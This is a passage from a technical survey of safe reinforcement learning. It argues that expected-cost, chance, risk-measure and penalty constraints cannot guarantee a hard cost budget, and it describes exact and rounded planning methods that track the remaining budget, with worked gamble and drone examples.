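These are strong assumptions, but an agent needs some prior knowledge to avoid ever breaching the cap while learning. Suppose the cap is 3 and the agent must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which costs 1 and the other 20. It doesn't know which is which, so whatever rule it uses to choose, at least one of the two possible assignments of costs makes it breach the cap with probability at least ½. It could learn an action's cost by trying it, but doing so could itself breach the cap.

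The survey by Zhao and colleagues separates methods that aim for safety only after training from those that also aim for it during training. Methods that guarantee safety during training assume something extra, such as a full model of the dynamics, a simulator the agent can query, or a known limit on how sharply the dynamics can change. An operator can also train the agent entirely in simulation, where breaches do no harm, but the simulator must then represent the real costs and transitions correctly.

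Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, study what an agent can achieve when it starts without knowing any safe actions. They assume that every state has a safe action, but the agent has to find it. They measure hard violation, which here is the sum of the amounts by which the chosen actions' expected costs exceed the cap. In the worst case, this sum must grow at least in proportion to √(HK) over K episodes of H steps.

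The algorithm's total violation grows at the same rate in K, so four times as many episodes produce about twice the total violation and half the average per episode. The algorithm starts with optimistic estimates of cost, so it tries actions with uncertain costs early and quickly learns which ones to avoid. It also multiplies any estimated overshoot by a penalty that rises after each breach and never falls, unlike the penalty in an ordinary Lagrangian method. This may be acceptable for a recommendation system, but it does not protect a robot that would be destroyed by the first breach.

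### Training for fewer breaches

Deep reinforcement learning methods usually aim for less than certainty that a limit is kept at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes a simple approach that sends the agent to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty after any breach. A finite penalty discourages breaches but doesn't rule them out. For example, a penalty of 1,000 for a breach with probability 0.0001 lowers the expected return by only 0.1, so the agent will take the risk if it raises the expected return by more than that.

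Another approach adds a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one before the agent carries it out. A filter is only as reliable as its predictions of cost, and it often has to learn these from data.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead train the policy itself to limit the highest step cost in an episode. Their method, SCPO, adds a variable to the state that records the highest step cost so far, and counts only increases in that variable toward the constraint. This avoids imposing a separate constraint at each step, which would make the computation grow almost as the cube of the number of steps. If the step costs are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the increases are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5. The constraint therefore limits an expected sum, E[max c_t] ≤ d, and standard methods for expected costs can be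 adapted to it.

Limiting the mean of the highest step cost is stricter than limiting the mean cost of each step separately. In the earlier example, where each of five steps costs 20 with probability 0.1, every step has a mean cost of 2, but the highest step cost has a mean of 8.2. Breaches are still possible, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. With a cap of 3, a policy whose highest step cost is 12 in a quarter of episodes and 0 in the rest satisfies the constraint, because the mean is 3.

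SCPO was tested on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting obstacles, with the cost cap set to zero. In theory, this cap rules out violations, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero with probability one. In practice, SCPO estimates the constraint from samples and approximates each update, so it cannot guarantee zero cost. The trained agents came close to zero and generally did better than agents trained with expected-cost constraints or safety filters.

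Limiting the cost of each step does not by itself keep the total within a budget. In tests with a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step of all the methods but a higher total cost per episode than several of them. The robot took longer routes around the hazards, and the extra steps added more to the total than the lower cost per step saved.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, go from the average form to the probable form. Their constraint adds k times the variance of the highest step cost to its mean and requires the sum to be at most d. The policy with a highest cost of 12 in a quarter of episodes has a mean of 3 and a variance of 27, so with k = 1 the sum is 30, far above the cap of 3. By Cantelli's inequality, a policy that meets the constraint stays within the cap with probability at least

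1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1),

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. If ψ is 1, k = 3 guarantees 90% and k = 10 guarantees about 99%. No finite k guarantees 100%.

### Limiting the tail of step costs

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply risk measures to the costs of single steps. For a random cost C, the measures they use generalise the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

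ρ(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[g(C − ν)] },

where the function g determines how heavily large costs count. For CVaR, g(x) = x⁺/(1−α).

Here C is the cost at a randomly chosen step. Lee and colleagues pool the steps of all episodes and give step t a weight of (1−γ)γᵗ, counting from zero, where γ is the discount factor. The constraint limits the tail of this pooled distribution, so it doesn't apply to each step separately. With γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of 0.0066%. An agent that spends 2,000 units at that step in every episode, and nothing at any other step, has a pooled 95% CVaR of about 2.6 and satisfies a limit of 3. Here too, because of discounting, an agent can satisfy the limit at any fixed α despite a large late cost.

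The pooling makes training easier. As before, fixing ν turns the constraint into an ordinary limit on expected discounted cost, with ν + g(c_t − ν) in place of c_t. The agent needs no extra state variable, because g applies to the cost of each step and not to the total.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks, in which each unsafe step cost 1, and added random noise to the agent's actions. They compared it with PPO trained without any constraint and averaged the last ten evaluation episodes:

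| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, constrained | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the method can strictly prevent violations. Ten episodes are too few to establish this, since an agent that breaches the limit in 10% of episodes on average has a 35% chance of completing ten without a breach. The method did reduce cost greatly, though. Reward fell by about 90% in the Button task but rose in the Push task, where avoiding hazards seems to have helped the agent perform the task.

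### A cap that follows the remaining budget

A defender of step limits can reply that the cap need not be fixed. Let b_t be the budget that remains before step t, so that b₁ = B and b_{t+1} = b_t − c_t, and require

c_t ≤ b_t at every step.

Since the remaining budget b_t equals B − (c₁ + … + c_{t−1}), the condition c_t ≤ b_t is the same as c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B. If it must hold with probability one at every step, it is the hard budget constraint. If the state includes the remaining budget, the condition is an ordinary limit on states that forbids the agent from entering any state where the remaining budget is negative.

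The survey by Wachi and colleagues proves a version of this equivalence for a limit on the final total, provided costs are never negative.

The moving cap solves both problems from the five-step example. An agent that spends 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1 has caps of 10, 9, 8, 2 and 1, so it can spend 6 at the third step. An agent that spends 3 at each of the first three steps has 1 unit left, so the cap prevents it from spending 3 again.

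This reply is correct, so the failures above come from caps that ignore past spending. But the agent can still reach a point where no action is allowed, for example when it has 1 unit left and every action uses 3. The backward calculation must therefore check every combination of state and remaining budget and find those from which the agent can always finish within its budget.

The learning guarantees do not carry over unchanged either. Amani and colleagues require a known action whose cost is strictly below the cap. When the remaining budget is zero, only an action with a negative cost, such as refuelling, meets this condition. The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues allows a moving cap but assumes that the best policy always keeps the cost of a step below the cap by some fixed margin. For a budget, this assumption means that the best policy never spends the last few units.

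## Why none of these constraints implies a hard budget

A hard budget implies most of the other constraints. If the running total never exceeds 10, the final total can't have a mean, quantile, CVaR or entropic risk above 10 either, because each of these lies between the smallest and largest totals that can occur. The reverse does not hold, for these reasons:

- A hard budget forbids every breach that has a positive probability, however small.
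- Every other constraint either allows some breach of positive probability or limits something other than the running total.
- An optimal policy earns the most reward that its constraint allows. If the agent can earn more by risking an allowed breach than it can in any other way, an optimal policy takes that risk.

So in some tasks, a perfectly trained agent under one of the other constraints will exceed its budget even though it could have stayed within it. The claim that every other constraint allows a breach still needs a proof, and one small example covers most cases.

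### An optional gamble

Suppose an episode has a single step and a budget B, and the agent can either decline or gamble. Declining has a cost and reward of 0, so a policy that always declines satisfies the hard budget. Gambling always earns a reward of 1, but with probability δ it incurs a cost M, which is greater than B. Otherwise its cost is 0.

Under any other constraint, the agent gambles if the constraint allows it. The gamble has a mean cost of δM. The α-quantile of the cost is 0 when δ is at most 1−α. The worst 1−α fraction of outcomes then includes every loss, so the CVaR is δM/(1−α). The entropic risk is (1/β) log(1 − δ + δ exp(βM)), so a bound on it gives an upper limit on δ. The table lists the resulting conditions and the largest δ that each allows when B = 10 and M = 500.

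| Constraint | The gamble passes if | Largest δ for M = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | δM ≤ B | 0.02 |
| 95% quantile | δ ≤ 1−α | 0.05 |
| 95% CVaR | δ ≤ 1−α and δM/(1−α) ≤ B | 0.001 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | δ ≤ (exp(βB) − 1)/(exp(βM) − 1) | about 10⁻²¹³ |

With δ = 0.001, the gamble has a mean of 0.5, a 95% quantile of 0 and a 95% CVaR of exactly 10. It satisfies all three constraints, so the agent gambles in every episode, and about once in a thousand episodes it spends fifty times its budget.

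With β = 1, this gamble fails the entropic risk constraint by a wide margin, and it would pass only if δ were too small to matter in practice. But the operator has to choose β, and with β = 0.009 the entropic risk is about 9.5, so the gamble passes. In principle, every condition in the table holds for any M once δ is small enough, so none of these constraints rules out an overrun, however large. The same is true of Tangri and Calliess's condition on the mean and variance. With a 5% tolerance, it allows a loss of 500 if δ is at most about 0.00002. Iterated CVaR is no stricter than static CVaR here, because the two are the same in a single step.

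A cap on the cost of each step rules out the gamble if it must hold with certainty and is below M. But it doesn't limit the total cost (see the previous section). If each of two steps offers a reward of 1 at a cost of 6, the best policy under a cap of 6 takes both rewards and incurs a total cost of 12, while a hard budget of 10 allows only one.

Wachi and colleagues sort the common constraints into those based on averages and those that must hold with probability one. They prove conversions within each group, but none from a limit on an average to a constraint that holds with probability one. One of the conversions helps explain why. When costs are non-negative, limiting the expected total is equivalent to requiring, at every step, that the average cost be no more than the average remaining budget. A hard budget requires the actual cost at every step to be no more than the actual remaining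 budget. In the earlier two-step example, the agent first loses 10 or 0 with equal probability, so it has 5 units left on average. The expected-cost constraint therefore lets it spend 5 on average at the next step, and some of that spending can occur in episodes where nothing is left.

### McMahan and Zhu's proof

This argument appears as a corollary in McMahan and Zhu's paper, which states that optimal and approximately optimal policies under expected-cost constraints, chance constraints "or their variants" can violate a hard budget by an arbitrary amount.

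The proof starts from the same two-step example, in which the coin-tossing policy earns as much as the careful policy, which spends only after a free first step. The example shows that an optimal policy can breach the budget, though not that it must, and this is enough to rule out a guarantee. If the state leaves out the first cost, the linear program can't represent the careful policy and returns the coin-tossing one.

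McMahan and Zhu make the breach arbitrarily large by changing the first cost to B/(2δ) with probability δ, which keeps its mean at B/2. With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is the earlier variant with a first cost of 500. No policy can avoid that cost in the example as written, so the example can't show that the expected-cost constraint led the agent to break a budget it could have kept. Their proof for chance constraints also uses a large first cost that the agent cannot avoid.

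The optional gamble fixes the proof. The agent can always decline it, and its loss can be arbitrarily large. The result is also stronger, because every optimal policy gambles whenever the constraint allows it. Even a policy whose expected reward is within 0.1 of the best must gamble at least 90% of the time.

McMahan and Zhu say that their observation extends to risk, quantile and instantaneous constraints, and that "slight modifications" of their examples cover the remaining cases, but they do not give these modifications. The gamble is an example for risk and quantile constraints, and the pair of actions that cost 6 each is an example for a cap on each step.

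Some methods end an episode as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. This prevents further costs, but not the one that caused the breach. The agent also keeps the reward it has collected so far. In the gamble, it would keep its reward of 1 and lose nothing by being stopped, so it would gamble no matter how large the loss or how small the budget.

Some optimal policies stay within the budget because exceeding it would earn no extra reward. Training may also end at a policy that spends less than its constraint allows. In both cases the budget holds because of the task or the training, so an operator who knows only that the constraint is satisfied can't rely on the budget being kept.

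### Training with a smaller budget

An operator could train the agent with a limit below the true budget and keep the difference as a reserve. This is a sound way to protect an average against learning errors, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses it for a constraint on a long-run average. If some policy satisfies the constraint with slack ζ, and the operator accepts a reward up to ε below the best, the method tightens the limit by only εζ/32. The policy it returns satisfies the original limit with high probability. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ε²ζ²), so halving ζ requires about four times as many.

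Tightening an average limit also reduces reward only slightly. If an action earns 1 and always uses 10 units of the budget, an agent with a mean limit of 9.9 units takes it 99% of the time and earns 0.99 on average.

A lower limit on an average still constrains only the average. In the gamble with M = 500 and δ = 0.001, if the mean limit is lowered from 10 to 0.25, the agent still gambles in half of all episodes. Lowering the CVaR limit from 10 to 5 has the same effect. Any mean or CVaR limit above zero leaves some probability of gambling. Lowering a quantile limit does nothing, because the gamble's quantile is already 0. If costs are never negative, a mean limit of zero stops the gambling, but it also forbids all ordinary spending.

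In the two-step example, the first cost alone averages 5. If a policy ignores this cost, a breach becomes impossible only when the mean limit falls to 5. The agent then never takes the reward and earns nothing, while the careful policy collects the reward in half of its episodes. McMahan and Zhu use this case to show that shrinking the budget can reduce the reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

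Setting the training limit below the true budget can have even worse results under a chance constraint. Suppose the true budget is 10, and the agent first has a 5% chance of losing 10 and otherwise loses nothing. It can then spend 10 for a reward. The operator sets the training limit at 9 and allows 5% of episodes to exceed it.

- After a loss of 10, the agent has already exceeded the limit of 9. Spending more doesn't count as another breach, so it takes the reward and ends with a total of 20.
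- After a free first step, taking the reward would bring the total to 10. This would be a new breach of the training limit, and the first loss has already used up the whole 5%, so the agent declines.

The agent therefore takes the reward only when doing so breaks the true budget. Under a hard budget of 10, it would do the opposite and collect the reward in 95% of episodes.

One can also shrink a hard budget, which is safe, but the best achievable reward can drop suddenly as the budget falls. If the only rewarded action uses exactly 10 units of the budget, a hard budget of 10 allows the full reward and a hard budget of 9.99 allows none. McMahan and Zhu use this kind of example to prove that the best reward under a hard budget is a discontinuous function of the budget.

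They nevertheless use a smaller budget. One of their approximate algorithms may overspend, but never by more than a known amount ε in any episode, so running it with a budget of B − ε keeps the total within B. This reserve works because the overrun has a known maximum, which a limit on the mean, CVaR or a quantile does not provide. The reward is guaranteed only to be at least the best achievable with the smaller budget. The loss of reward was small in their tests, which used generated tasks of 10 to 50 steps with random costs and rewards and allowed for an overrun of 10%. Even in the worst of ten trials at each length, the reward was close to that of an algorithm that earns at least the true optimum but may overspend.

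### Allowing only a tiny probability of breach

A chance constraint can amount to a hard budget if its tolerance is small enough. In a finite MDP with a fixed number of steps, a deterministic policy can produce only finitely many episodes. If every possible episode that breaches the budget has a probability above the tolerance, a policy that satisfies the constraint can't breach the budget. As described earlier, the same is true of a CVaR constraint if 1−α is small enough.

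Setting the tolerance below a gamble's chance of breaking the budget rules out the gamble only if the policy is deterministic. Suppose the tolerance is one in a million and the gamble breaks the budget once in a thousand tries. An agent that gambles in one episode out of a thousand, chosen at random, has a breach probability of exactly one in a million. The agent can meet any tolerance above zero by gambling less often.

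Even for deterministic policies, the required tolerance can be extremely small. Suppose an agent earns a reward at each of 50 steps, and a fair coin decides whether each step costs 0.204 or nothing. Forty-nine costs add up to 9.996, and fifty add up to 10.2. The agent exceeds a budget of 10 only if all 50 steps incur the cost, which has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The policy satisfies the constraint at any larger tolerance.

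No one could check such a tolerance by sampling. With γ = 0.99, the safety term in Lu and Yi's bound would be at least 10³² samples for each state and action. The same difficulty arises at much larger tolerances in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The paper bounds how far policies can overshoot their constraint during training, and suggests tightening the constraint by that bound so that the original is satisfied exactly with high probability. For a breach probability of at most 0.001, the bound must also be below 0.001. The formula for the bound then requires nearly nine million episodes for a single update at 95% confidence, even if the estimates have no bias. As the tolerance approaches zero, the number of episodes grows without limit.

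An operator who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the breach probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples. But they also know which transitions are possible, so they can check directly whether any sequence of them breaks the budget.

### Testing for breaches

Another option is to run the trained agent many times and deploy it only if it never exceeds the budget. If each episode independently has a breach probability p, then n episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which deals with adverse events in small medical trials, derives the upper 95% confidence limit on p by setting this equal to 0.05:

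p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no events doesn't show that a treatment never causes the suspected harm.

Evaluators of AI systems use the same calculation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions in 20 test cases, with an upper limit of 13.9% on their rate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of AI agents that work on networks, plans a few hundred runs for each condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time, which requires at least 299 runs, all without damage.

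An agent that takes the gamble with δ = 0.001 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes without a breach. Showing with 95% confidence that its breach probability is at most 0.001 would take about 3,000 clean episodes. For the agent with the 50 coin tosses, showing the same for a limit of 2⁻⁵⁰ would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ clean episodes, which is more than a century of testing at a million episodes per second. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states a related theorem. For a given safety threshold and maximum feasible number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is never informative evidence of safety.

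The upper limit of 3/n is above zero for every finite n, so tests without a violation can't establish a hard budget where chance is involved. Their results also apply only to the conditions tested. But if the policy and the environment are both deterministic, testing every possible starting state once shows whether the budget is always kept.

### Penalising a breach

Suppose the agent loses λ units of reward whenever it exceeds its budget. The gamble is then worth 1 − λδ on average, and the agent takes it whenever λδ is less than 1. With δ = 0.001, the penalty has to exceed 1,000 to deter the agent. If the breach requires 50 unlucky coin tosses, the penalty has to exceed about 10¹⁵ for each unit of reward at stake. Unlike under a chance constraint, randomising does not help the agent, because each try at a gamble with a negative expected value lowers its average reward.

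For any one finite task, some finite penalty is therefore large enough, and several papers defend penalties on this basis. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty is always enough to make the agent avoid failure wherever possible while still earning the most reward the safety constraint allows. Any larger penalty also works. The paper also cites a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed a standard method for expected-cost constraints.

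The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that each action in a given state always has the same result. This removes the difficulty in the gamble, because under a given policy failure is either certain or impossible, so the agent can't discount the penalty by a small probability.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large the penalty must be in the deterministic case. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every later step. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. An optimal agent then always chooses safe actions if

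C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, any C above 0.11 is enough. Such a small penalty works because the agent keeps paying it, and because it also gives up all future reward.

They also outline an extension to random dynamics. An action counts as unsafe if it leads to failure with probability at least p even when the agent does its best afterwards, and they assume that every unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty C divides by qγᴴ − p, but they say q can't exceed p, which makes the divisor negative. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty then satisfies the inequality from which they derive the formula.

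The formula does work if safe actions carry no risk at all, as a hard budget requires. Setting the risk of a safe action to zero gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/(qγᴴ) − r_max.

This differs from the deterministic formula only by the factor q. If an unsafe action leads to failure once in a thousand tries, the required C rises from 0.11 to about 1,105, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, reach a similar result for tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Their threshold for the penalty is usually

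(r_max − r_min) D/C,

where D is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends. C here stands for controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. More precisely, for each pair of policies they take the largest difference in this probability over all starting states, and C is the smallest such difference for any pair. A penalty above the threshold makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of an unsafe ending.

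In the gamble, D is 1 and C is δ, so the threshold is 1/δ, or 1,000 when δ = 0.001. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that the optimal policy is unsafe with any smaller penalty, whatever the rewards. The threshold is exact for the gamble, but the general claim is too strong, since an agent needs no penalty if the safe action already earns more.

Computing C requires the probability of an unsafe ending under every policy, which the agent doesn't know. The practical algorithm therefore sets C to 1, its value in a deterministic environment where safe endings are reachable, and estimates the rest from the values the agent has learned. In a random environment, the penalty grows as the agent keeps entering unsafe states, so the agent has to breach its budget before the penalty can become large enough to stop it.

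Choosing an enormous penalty from the start is also a problem, because it can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 for entering lava in a small grid world where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones made learning slower.

Combining a penalty with a chance constraint doesn't enforce a hard budget either. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) combines them for agents that must work within different budgets, but an agent can still exceed its budget if it does so rarely enough to satisfy the chance constraint and gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

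Only an infinite penalty works for every δ, because any positive probability of an infinite loss outweighs any finite reward. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses infinite penalties to represent constraints that must hold with probability one. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason under a cost limit, proves that its agent satisfies the limit with probability one as the penalty goes to infinity, provided that some policy can satisfy it. A learning algorithm can't average infinite losses with ordinary rewards, so in practice one has to remove the offending actions from the agent's choices.

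## Enforcing the budget by tracking what remains

An agent can keep a hard budget by limiting the cost of each step to what remains, as long as it also avoids states from which it cannot stay within the budget. McMahan and Zhu show how to find the best policy of this kind by turning the task into an MDP without constraints, which standard algorithms can solve.

### From a hard budget to an ordinary MDP

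The method adds the running total to the state. Each augmented state is a pair (s, x), where s is the ordinary state and x is the amount spent before the current step. The planner then works as follows:

1. It starts from the pair (s₀, 0), because the agent has spent nothing yet.
2. In each pair (s, x), it permits an action only if x + c ≤ B for every cost c that the action could have. A single possible cost that doesn't fit rules the action out, however unlikely that cost is.
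3. It lists every pair that the permitted actions could lead to, and repeats the check for those pairs until it reaches the end of the episode.
4. It works backwards through the listed pairs and finds the best permitted action in each.

The backward calculation is

V_h(s, x) = max over permitted a of { r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′, x + c)] },

where V is 0 after the last step. A pair with no permitted action is a dead end and has a value of −∞. Any action with a positive chance of reaching a dead end then also has a value of −∞, so the planner avoids it wherever there is an alternative. If the starting pair itself has a value of −∞, no policy can keep the budget, and the algorithm reports that the task is infeasible.

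Planning in an MDP normally needs only the backward calculation. Here it also needs the forward pass, because a running total could in principle be any number. The forward pass lists only the totals the agent can reach, which keeps the new MDP finite, provided each action has finitely many possible costs.

The agent needs to know only its current state and running total, because two histories that match on both leave it with the same options. McMahan and Zhu prove that no policy that keeps the budget, even one that uses the whole history, earns more reward than the policy this method finds.

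The policy doesn't need to be random either, unlike the best policies under an expected-cost constraint. Any random policy that keeps the budget can be made deterministic by replacing each random choice with the best of the actions it might have taken. The new policy can only produce episodes that were already possible under the old one, so its highest running total is no higher. Its expected reward is at least as high.

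The construction also works for limits that change from step to step. An operator could allow 4 units by the end of the first step and 10 by the end of the third, and the planner would check each action against the limit for that step.

### A three-step example

Suppose a drone has 10 units of charge. It can survey a site, then deliver a parcel, and must finish by flying home.

| Step | Action | Reward | Cost |
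|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey | 4 | 2 with probability 0.8, 6 with probability 0.2 |
| 1 | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Deliver slowly | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Deliver fast | 7 | 3 with probability 0.9, 9 with probability 0.1 |
| 2 | Skip | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Fly home | 0 | 4 |

Both actions in step 1 pass the check, so the drone may have spent 0, 2 or 6 units before step 2. Flying home costs 4, so any total above 6 before step 3 is a dead end. Working backwards gives these values for step 2:

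| Spent so far | Deliver slowly | Deliver fast | Skip | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −∞ | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | not permitted | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | −∞ | not permitted | 0 | 0 |

The check rules out fast delivery after a total of 2 or 6, because a cost of 9 would bring the total to 11 or 15. But it allows two choices that the backward calculation rules out. Fast delivery after a total of 0 would, one time in ten, leave the drone with 1 unit, too little to fly home. Slow delivery after a total of 6 would bring the total to exactly 10, leaving nothing for the return flight.

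At step 1, surveying is worth 4 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and waiting is worth 5. The drone therefore surveys, then delivers slowly if the survey used 2 units and skips the delivery if it used 6. In both cases it gets home having used exactly 10 units. A drone that kept within the budget but ignored how much the survey used could earn at most 5.

The guarantee reduces the reward. If the operator limited only the mean cost to 10, the best policy would always deliver fast and survey in six episodes out of seven. It would earn about 10.4 on average but run out of charge in about a quarter of its episodes.

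### Finding dead ends from costs alone

An operator can find the dead ends before considering any rewards. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, do this for damage that comes in single units, with a limit on how many units the agent may suffer in an episode. For each state and action, they calculate the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can be certain to finish within its limit. For other non-negative costs, the same calculation becomes

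m(s, a) = max over possible c and s′ of { c + min over a′ of m(s′, a′) },

with m equal to 0 once the episode is over. The agent may take action a only if its remaining budget is at least m(s, a).

In the drone example, flying home needs 4 units. At step 2, skipping needs 4, slow delivery 8 and fast delivery 13. Surveying needs 6 + 4 = 10, which is exactly what the drone starts with. If the survey uses 2 units, the drone has 8 left and may deliver slowly. If it uses 6, the drone has 4 left and must skip. These are the same decisions as before, but the agent now makes only one comparison per action, which already accounts for the flight home.

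As in worst-path reinforcement learning, the exact probabilities don't matter, so m is much easier to learn than the best policy. Castellano and colleagues assume a simulator that the agent can query from any state, and a known number μ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least μ. To see every possible transition at least once with probability 1−δ, it is enough to sample each state-action pair

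(1/μ) log(2S²A/δ)

times, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,520 samples per pair. The number doesn't depend on the length of the episode. It also doesn't grow without limit as the permitted breach probability goes to zero, as it does in Lu and Yi's bound for chance constraints. But if the true μ is smaller than the operator believes, the agent may never see a dangerous transition and will then treat a risky action as safe.

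Castellano and colleagues also give a small example of why an agent needs to keep count of the damage. The agent can go left, which earns 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, or right, which ends the episode. With a limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. An agent that doesn't keep count must always go right, because with any fixed chance of going left it could cause a sixth unit of damage. If the limit applies only to the average, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Like the policy that counts, it earns 5 on average, but it exceeds 5 units of damage in about 33% of episodes.

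### Why stopping after a breach is weaker

Some knapsack-style models also keep a running total, but they use it only to end the episode after a breach. As explained earlier, the agent can still benefit from unsafe actions under this rule.

Suppose the drone's operator used such a rule, and the drone lost the reward for any step in which it broke the budget. The best policy would be to survey and then always deliver fast, for an average reward of 4 + 0.9 × 7 = 10.3. The drone would exceed the budget in 28% of episodes. In some of these, it would deliver the parcel and run out of charge on the way home, when it has no reward left to lose, and ending the episode would not recover the drone.

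A stopping rule can protect the budget by ending the episode as soon as the remaining budget no longer covers the largest possible cost of the next step. This wastes some of the budget, because an action with a lower cost might still have fit. It also works only if stopping uses none of the budget, as when a program stops buying advertising, but not when a drone still has to fly home.

### How hard the computation is

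Finding the best policy under a hard budget is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this by encoding the knapsack problem as Lu and Yi do, with one item to take or leave at each step. The problem is NP-hard even with a single state, two actions and no randomness.

It is easy to find a policy that keeps a single budget, if one exists. The agent can always choose the action with the smallest m(s, a), and if this policy doesn't keep the budget, no policy does. But finding a policy that keeps two budgets is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu's proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent must charge the next number to one of two accounts, each with a budget of half the overall sum. For the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, each budget is 9, and the agent can keep both by charging 3 and 6 to one account and 4 and 5 to the other. Because the numbers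 add up to exactly the two budgets combined, any policy that keeps both budgets solves the splitting problem.

This also rules out the usual compromise of an efficient algorithm that always keeps both budgets and earns close to the best reward, because that algorithm would still have to find a policy that keeps both budgets.

The exact method is nevertheless fast when few different running totals can occur. Its running time is proportional to

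H S² A n D,

where H is the number of steps, n is the largest number of possible costs for one action, and D is the largest number of different running totals at any step. If all costs are non-negative whole numbers and the budget is 10, D is at most 11, however long the episode. With costs in hundredths of a unit, it is at most 1,001. In general, costs that take k binary digits to write down give a D of at most H × 2^(k+1) for a single budget.

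McMahan and Zhu note that computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the running time is technically polynomial on any real machine. This helps little in practice, because for 32-bit numbers the bound on D is more than eight billion times H. In the worst case, each choice to take or leave an item leads to a new total, so 15 steps can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals and 50 steps about 10¹⁵.

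### Rounding the costs

McMahan and Zhu reduce the number of totals by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a unit ℓ, then apply the same method to the rounded costs. The rounded total falls short of the true one by at most ℓ per step, so over H steps the agent can overspend by at most Hℓ. Setting ℓ = ε/H limits the overspending to ε. Any policy that keeps the budget under the true costs also keeps it under the rounded costs, so the resulting policy's reward is at least as high as that of the best policy under the exact budget.

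For example, suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator accepts a breach of at most 1 unit, so that ℓ = 0.1. An agent that spends 1.09 at every step has a rounded total of 10.0 and a true total of 10.9. An operator who can't accept any breach can run the same algorithm with a budget of 9, but then only the weaker guarantee on reward described earlier applies.

Refuelling can produce very low running totals, but the planner doesn't have to list them all. Once the remaining budget covers the largest possible cost at every remaining step, the agent can no longer overspend, so the algorithm treats all totals this low as one. This requires an upper limit on the cost of a step. The rounded method is efficient only if that limit isn't vastly larger than the budget, and McMahan and Zhu prove that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable when costs can be negative.

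The timing tests for both methods used knapsack tasks with random costs and rewards between 0 and 1. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded method took about two seconds for 100 steps when allowed to overspend by 10%, and 0.0008 seconds when allowed to spend up to twice the budget. In these tests, the budget was at least as large as the number of steps, so no policy could have exceeded it. The results therefore don't show how well the methods handle a tight budget.

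In another test, with up to 14 steps, the version that never overspends earned the best possible reward in nearly every trial. This test was also easy, because the larger of its two budgets was 10, and 14 costs that average 0.5 rarely add up to that much.

### Sauté RL

A table of states and totals is impractical for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts the idea to neural networks. It leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and modifies the environment. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations and changes the task cost, which the agent tries to minimise. At each step, the agent incurs the ordinary task cost while the remaining budget is zero or more, and a fixed penalty n once it is negative.

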